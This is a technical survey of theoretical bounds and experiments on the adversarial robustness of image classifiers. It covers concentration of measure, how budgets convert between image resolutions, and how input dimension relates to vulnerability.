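This is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all the volume lies close to any set that fills at least half of the space. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, used it to limit the robustness of every possible classifier on the unit cube. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest probability density of that class's images, where a density of 1 everywhere would mean pure static. Then, for ℓ2 budgets,

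robust accuracy on the class ≤ U × exp(−πε²) ÷ (2πε)

The proof has three steps:

1. Let B be the part of the cube where the classifier gives any other label. It fills at least half of the cube.
2. Add to B every point within ε of it. Whatever the shape of B, the remaining volume is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε).
3. Every robust image of the class lies in that remaining volume. The density never exceeds U, so the probability of drawing such an image is at most U times the volume.

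The second step uses a known result for the normal distribution. If a set has at least half the probability, the share of points farther than t from it is at most exp(−t²/2)/(√(2π) × t). A smooth map turns normally distributed numbers into evenly distributed pixel values and shrinks distances by a factor of at least √(2π). Changes of up to ε in the cube therefore cover all changes of up to t = √(2π) × ε in the normally distributed numbers, which gives the formula. Shafahi and colleagues printed −2πε² in the exponent, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected it to −πε².

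With U = 1 and ε = 1, robust accuracy is at most 0.7%. In a 224 × 224 image, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1 changes each value by an average of only 0.7/255.

The theorem gives no useful limit for the usual ℓ∞ budgets. At 8/255, the right side is about 5 even when U is 1, and robust accuracy can't exceed 1. A better proof would hardly help, because some classifiers come close to the best ℓ∞ robustness that this approach allows. For example, a classifier that checks whether one particular pixel value exceeds 0.5 has an adversarial distance of at least 8/255 on about 94% of static pictures.

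*Limitations of adversarial robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) extended the ℓ2 limit to a wider family of distributions, including the normal distribution. If a classifier mislabels a share e of a class, an attacker can fool it on most other images of that class with a budget slightly above σ × √(2 ln(1/e)), where σ measures the natural variation within the class. For an error rate of 1%, that is about 3σ. Dohmatob also states that changing each of an image's n values by about σ/√n is enough. This is correct as a typical change per value, but not as an ℓ∞ budget, which caps the change to every value. For example, if a classifier uses only one pixel value, the attacker has to move that value all the way to the threshold.

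### Photographs do not fill the cube

The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues limits robustness only if U is not too large. If the images of a class were spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides of length ½, the cube's volume would be 2⁻ⁿ, so U would be 2ⁿ. For CIFAR-10-sized images, the theorem would then give no limit until ε reached about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two images of pure noise.

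Photographs occupy far less of the cube than that. If they lay exactly on a lower-dimensional manifold, their volume would be zero and U would be infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the manifold by adding a little random noise to every pixel value. But with noise of up to 4/255 in either direction, U is still so large that the limit would apply only to changes larger than any possible within the cube.

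Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoided the density assumption. They assumed that a generator produces the images from D random, normally distributed numbers. The generator is smooth if small changes to these numbers cause small changes to the image. Let L be the largest distance the image can move per unit of change in the numbers. If no label covers more than half of the images, then for every classifier

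P[a change of size η or less alters the label] ≥ 1 − √(π/2) × exp(−(η/L)²/2)

At η = 2L this probability is at least 83%. If the images are scaled so that their typical norm is √D, and L is 1, a change of 2L is 20% of the image's norm for D = 100 but only 2% for D = 10,000. The result depends on the number of independent ways in which the images vary and on the smoothness of the generator, not on the number of pixels.

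This limit was loose for real networks. For a CIFAR-10 generator with 100 random inputs, it implied that at least a quarter of images could be misclassified with changes of no more than 10% of the image's norm. Fawzi and colleagues found that changes of 0.2% were enough on an adversarially trained network and 0.02% on an ordinary one. The theorem allows classifiers 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained network, so it can't explain why both networks failed at such small changes.

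The limit also applies to people, since a person sorting pictures is a classifier. Fawzi and colleagues therefore reason that if human vision is robust to small changes, no smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs can describe natural images.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, studied when a robust classifier can exist. They call a distribution concentrated if a set of exponentially small volume contains most of its probability. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call this "localised", to avoid confusion with concentration of measure. In symbols, some set S must satisfy

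P[x is in S] ≥ 1 − b and volume of S ≤ C × exp(−an)

for constants a, b and C. A robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, at a rate that depends on the perturbation budget. Localisation isn't sufficient, because two tiny regions could lie right next to each other. But if the regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist.

Suppose the same brightness classifier is applied to "dark" pictures whose values are all within 0.01 of 0.25 and "bright" pictures whose values are all within 0.01 of 0.75. Each picture is now at an ℓ2 distance of at least 0.24 × √n from the boundary. This minimum is about 13 for a 32 × 32 picture and 166 for a 400 × 400 picture. The distance grows with resolution, but the necessary change per value stays at 0.24 or more.

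### Copying pixels leaves the limit unchanged

Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of pixel count by enlarging MNIST. They replaced each pixel of a handwritten digit with a b × b block of identical pixels, so the images in this "big MNIST" have more pixels but no more detail.

If images are enlarged by turning each pixel into a b × b block of identical pixels, the best achievable robustness stays the same when the ℓ2 budget is multiplied by b. Suppose every classifier for the small images is vulnerable at budget ε on some share of them. Any classifier for the large images can also label small ones if a program enlarges them first. By assumption, an ℓ2 change of ε fools this combination on that share of images. Enlargement turns that into a change of bε, so the classifier for large images is vulnerable at bε on the same share. Conversely, any classifier for small images can label large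 ones if a program first averages each block. Averaging shrinks any ℓ2 change by a factor of at least b, so if a change of bε to the large image fools this combination, a change of at most ε to the small image fools the original classifier.

When Shafahi and colleagues trained similar networks on digit images of different sizes, ordinary training did not reach this limit, and the networks for larger images were far easier to fool. With adversarial training, the results followed the theorem. The 56 × 56 network withstood ℓ2 changes about twice as large as the 28 × 28 network, and the 112 × 112 network withstood changes twice as large again. The extra vulnerability of the ordinary networks therefore came from their training.

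Image content had a large effect on vulnerability even when the images had nearly the same dimension. A 56 × 56 digit has 3,136 values and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072, and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable than the digit networks, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of photographs.

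### Converting a budget to another resolution

The same reasoning gives a rule for converting budgets. If each pixel becomes a b × b block, the ℓ∞ norm of a change stays the same, the ℓ2 norm grows by b and the ℓ1 norm grows by b². The mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value, also stays the same:

MSE = ‖δ‖₂² ÷ n

The table converts three CIFAR-10 budgets.

| Norm | Factor | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 | 400 × 400 |
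|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 8/255 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| ℓ2 | ratio of widths | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.25 |
| ℓ1 | ratio of widths, squared | 4 | 196 | 625 |

If an evaluator keeps an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 when moving from 32 × 32 to 400 × 400 images, the typical change allowed per pixel value shrinks by a factor of 12.5. The classifier may then look more robust only because the test is easier.

The conversion rule is exact when the larger image is made by copying pixels. A real high-resolution photograph also contains new detail, and an attacker can change neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, so equal budgets don't guarantee equally visible changes. Standard budgets don't always follow the rule. For example, RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is half its budget for CIFAR-10, but the rule would make the two equal.

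### From 64 to 400 pixels a side

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues published the most direct test on real pictures. They shrank large images to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels, so the input dimension n rose from 12,288 to 480,000 while the subjects stayed the same.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | What the classifier must identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 4,500 | 15 | The kind of vegetable seed |
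| Food-30 | 15,000 | 30 | The dish |
| ResynthDB | 17,411 | 10 | Which AI image generator made the picture |

The experiments used four network designs: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier attached to CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. Each design had an undefended version and three defended ones, which used adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input or an AI denoiser. With four resolutions and three datasets, this made 192 networks.

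Before attacking the networks, the researchers measured how much of the cube each class occupies. They drew the smallest box around a class's images, with its sides along the directions in which the images vary most independently, and calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box) ÷ n

The volume is then exp(−λn), and the typical side of the box has length exp(−λ). A box in n dimensions has no volume unless there are more than n images, so this measurement used images only 32 to 96 pixels wide, with flipped, rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies added until each class had at least 30,000 images.

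| Dataset | Average λ at 32 × 32 | Average λ at 96 × 96 | Typical side at 32 × 32 | Typical side at 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

The volumes shrink faster than exponentially with n because λ also rises with n. Part of this rise may be an artefact of the sample size. At 96 × 96, n is 27,648, so 30,000 images are barely enough to span the box, and they probably understate the variation in many directions. At 32 × 32, by comparison, there are about ten images per dimension.

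The volumes are still far too small for the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues to apply. The theorem gives a useful limit only when the MSE of the allowed change exceeds roughly λ/π. For VegSeed at 64 × 64, where the average λ is 1.82, this threshold is about 0.58, but the attacks needed an MSE of less than 0.001.

### How large the successful changes were

The researchers attacked each network with up to 5,000 small steps of PGD, with a perturbation limit so large that the projection had no effect. They then found the MSE at which the attack had succeeded on 90% of the images that the network originally labelled correctly. The table gives this MSE for the most robust network at each resolution, in units of 10⁻⁴.

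| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 | 1.00 | 0.736 | 0.432 | 15-fold |
| Food-30 | 3.16 | 1.49 | 0.865 | 0.568 | 6-fold |
| ResynthDB | 0.711 | 0.375 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 23-fold |

By this measure, every Food-30 network became easier to fool at each step up in resolution. ResynthDB had two small exceptions, both with MobileNet.

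On ResynthDB, the most robust network was an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 × 64 but CLIP with JPEG compression at 400 × 400. The MobileNet's figure fell about 340-fold, while the figure for CLIP with JPEG compression fell only 7-fold. On Food-30, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust at every resolution, so it is the clearest case to examine in other units.

| Width | MSE (10⁻⁴) | Typical change per value | Total ℓ2 size | ℓ2 size if the pixels were only copied |
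|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3.16 | 4.5/255 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| 128 | 1.49 | 3.1/255 | 2.71 | 3.94 |
| 256 | 0.865 | 2.4/255 | 4.12 | 7.88 |
| 400 | 0.568 | 1.9/255 | 5.22 | 12.3 |

The typical change is the square root of the MSE, and the ℓ2 size is the square root of n × MSE. As the image width rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the MSE fell to less than a fifth of its value, but the ℓ2 size rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. The last column shows what the ℓ2 size would be if it grew from its 64 × 64 value in proportion to the width, as it would for an equally robust network on copied pixels.

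An evaluator could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same attacks. At a fixed ℓ2 budget of 3, the attack succeeds on more than 90% of images at 64 × 64 and on less than 90% at 400 × 400, so the high-resolution network looks more robust. At a fixed MSE of 10⁻⁴, the low-resolution network looks more robust. The fixed MSE is the fairer comparison if the images are displayed at the same size, because it allows the same typical change per pixel at both resolutions.

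At higher resolution, the total ℓ2 size of a successful perturbation rose for all 16 combinations of network and defence on Food-30. On ResynthDB it fell for seven of the 16, all using MobileNet or ResNet-50. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution matters more when a task depends on weak cues, and the traces that identify an image generator are often faint.

Higher resolution also improved clean accuracy. At very small perturbation budgets, a high-resolution network could therefore have higher robust accuracy than a low-resolution one, even though its correctly labelled images were easier to attack.

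### Forcing a particular wrong label

The study also measured targeted attacks, which have to produce a chosen wrong label. Averaged over the possible targets, targeted attacks on the most robust Food-30 network needed 3.6 times the MSE of an untargeted attack at 64 × 64 and 2.6 times at 400 × 400. On ResynthDB, the ratio fell at first as resolution increased, but was higher at 400 × 400 (3.9) than at 64 × 64 (3.5).

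Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that, under the assumptions of the cube theorem, the extra perturbation needed to force a particular label becomes negligible in high dimensions. If every label covers at least a share V of the cube, it adds about √(ln(1/V)/π) to the ℓ2 budget. For V = 1/1,000, that is about 1.5 at any resolution. The theorem assumes bounded density, which their own measurements cast doubt on, so it may not explain why the measured ratios fell.

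### What could distort the trend

All the measured sizes come from one family of attacks, which may overestimate the adversarial distance by more at one resolution than at another. JPEG compression makes this more likely because it can mask gradients. The study did not run minimum-norm attacks such as FMN or gradient-free attacks.

Each test set contained only a tenth of the images, and VegSeed's had just 450. At a 90% success rate, that gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which makes individual entries uncertain but is unlikely to explain a 15-fold drop.

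A larger concern is that adversarial training used up to 200 steps with a step size of 0.01 at every resolution. If each step had an ℓ2 length of 0.01, as is usual for ℓ2 PGD, the training examples could be at most 2 away from the original image. The equivalent distance at 400 × 400 is 12.5, so the high-resolution networks may have had much weaker training relative to their image size. But the undefended networks also became easier to fool, so weaker training can't account for the whole trend.

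The CLIP results have to be interpreted separately because the program resized every picture to 224 × 224 before passing it to CLIP, so the number of values entering the network stayed the same. An attack on a 64 × 64 picture could make only smooth changes to the enlarged image, while an attack on a larger picture could also change fine detail. The MSE for undefended CLIP on Food-30 still fell 6.5-fold as resolution increased, which shows that the range of changes available to the attacker can matter even when the network's input size is fixed.

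The study does not control for the extra detail in higher-resolution pictures. One control would be to enlarge the 64 × 64 pictures to 400 × 400, which adds pixels but no detail, and train networks on them. If those networks were as easy to fool as the ones trained on real 400 × 400 pictures, the cause would be the pixel count and the way networks learn from it.

### Gradients that grow with the number of inputs

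Increasing the resolution from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 multiplies the number of pixels by 39. The MSE of a successful perturbation would stay constant if robustness scaled as it does when an image is enlarged by copying pixels, and would fall 39-fold if the perturbation's total ℓ2 size stayed constant. On Food-30, the MSE fell by a factor of 5 to 28, depending on the network and defence.

A linear classifier illustrates both possibilities. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights w₁ to wₙ, and an ℓ∞ change of ε can move the score by

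ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose the weights are random and independent, and their size falls as 1/√n so that the scores keep the same spread as n grows. The sum in brackets then grows like √n, so the change an attacker must make to each value shrinks as 1/√n. Going from 64 to 400 pixels per side reduces this change by a factor of 6.25. The ℓ2 size of the required perturbation stays constant.

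If a classifier for copied pixels splits each original weight equally among the copies, the sum in brackets and the ℓ∞ budget an attacker needs stay the same. High dimension is harmful here only if the weights don't reflect the similarity of neighbouring pixels.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues studied this effect in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), which approximates networks by their gradients. According to Shafahi and colleagues, one of its results is that the Lipschitz constant of untrained networks with random weights becomes large in high dimensions. This fits the ordinary big-MNIST networks, which lost robustness even though a classifier that averaged each block would not have. But training changes the weights, so this result doesn't establish how much of the effect remains afterwards.

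### How many dimensions the attacker can use

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues kept the network fixed and let PGD change only a random subset of pixel values, chosen anew for each image. They tested an ImageNet ResNet-50 on 10,000 images, as well as smaller networks for CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

Let s be the fraction of dimensions the attacker can change, and ε the perturbation budget. The success rate depended almost entirely on ε × s for ℓ∞ budgets and on ε × √s for ℓ2 budgets. An attacker who can change only a quarter of the dimensions therefore needs about four times the ℓ∞ budget, or twice the ℓ2 budget, to succeed as often as one who can change them all. Success dropped markedly only when s was below about 10%.

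The linear classifier behaves the same way. With a quarter of the values, the attacker can use only about a quarter of the sum of absolute weights, so the ℓ∞ budget must be four times as large.

One can apply this rule to resolution by treating a 64 × 64 attack as an attack on a 400 × 400 picture that must change whole blocks of pixels together. Such an attack can use only 12,288 of the 480,000 dimensions, or 2.6%. If the network's gradient had no smooth structure, this restriction would multiply the necessary ℓ2 budget by √39, or 6.25. Enlarging a 64 × 64 perturbation to 400 × 400 also multiplies its ℓ2 size by 6.25, so the two effects would cancel and a successful perturbation would have the same ℓ2 size at both resolutions. For the Food-30 ResNet-50, the size rose 2.65-fold instead. That would be consistent with a partly smooth gradient, although the study trained a separate network at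 each resolution, and these networks could differ in other ways.

### The gap between ambient and intrinsic dimension

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to the directions that lead off the data manifold. They model the data as clusters on flat k-dimensional pieces of an n-dimensional space, with a small random shift for each cluster. A trained network learns these shifts because they help separate the clusters in the training data. Real images hardly vary in those directions, so the network can label them correctly and still be easy to fool.

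Haldar and colleagues proved that a two-layer network trained to convergence without any defence has a successful off-manifold perturbation whose ℓ∞ size shrinks towards zero as n − k grows. If the cluster shifts keep the same total size, the bound on the perturbation's ℓ2 size levels off at a constant. The result applies to ordinary training and does not establish whether a more robust classifier exists.

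One experiment tested the idea by adding a grey border to MNIST digits, which raises n without changing the distance between any two images. The networks became easier to fool as the border grew. A classifier that ignores the border would be exactly as robust as before, so the loss of robustness again came from training.

They also trained ResNet-18 networks to distinguish dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at three sizes.

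| Width | Ambient dimension n | Estimated intrinsic dimension k |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 20.9 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 21.9 |
| 320 | 307,200 | 22.8 |

All the networks reached about 99% accuracy, but the higher-resolution ones were more vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks of up to 16/255. The estimated intrinsic dimension of the images, k, stayed nearly constant as resolution increased. This supports the idea that the gap between intrinsic and ambient dimension was growing, although such estimates can miss fine detail.

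Haldar and colleagues suggest that adversarial training closes the gap, because adversarial examples fill all n dimensions around the manifold. If it closed the gap completely, adversarially trained networks should not become easier to fool as n − k grows. But the adversarially trained networks that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested did become easier to fool, at least when the perturbation is measured per pixel value. This may be because their training covered too small a distance at high resolution.

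### The dimension of a network's class regions

Salvatore and colleagues attribute the problem to the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. In March 2026 they reported that this set has thousands of dimensions, while the set of natural photographs of a class has about 20.

To sample a region, they started from random static and changed it by gradient ascent until the network's confidence in the class passed 90% on CIFAR-10 or 80% on ImageNet. They then measured how widely the resulting pictures spread with the participation ratio:

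(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)² ÷ (v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²)

Here v₁ to vₙ are the variances along the n main directions of the sample. If the sample varies equally along ten directions and not at all along the rest, the ratio is 10. If one direction accounts for nearly all the variance, the ratio is close to 1.

| Network | Ambient dimension n | Network's class region | Natural photographs of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
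| Undefended, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Undefended, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| Most robust, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |

A nearest-neighbour method estimated the intrinsic dimension of the CIFAR-10 photographs at about 20. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional class regions, and the ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

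Salvatore and colleagues explain the link with a simple model. If a class region were a randomly placed ellipsoid in the CIFAR-10 cube, its average squared distance from a random point would fall from about 500 to about 50 as its dimension rose from near zero to 3,072. A region that extends in almost every direction is close to almost every image, so a small perturbation can reach it.

The correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it seems, because the sampling method itself produces part of it. The search starts from static, which varies equally in all n directions. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops after a tiny change, so the samples are still almost pure static and their participation ratio is close to n. On a robust network, the search has to change the static much more, which can concentrate the variation in fewer directions. The participation ratio may therefore largely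 reflect how far the search had to move.

The comparison with human concepts is also indirect, because the figures of 10 and 20 describe collections of photographs. People can recognise a cat in drawings, noisy pictures and many other images that no such collection contains, so the set of all pictures a person would confidently call a cat could have a much higher dimension.
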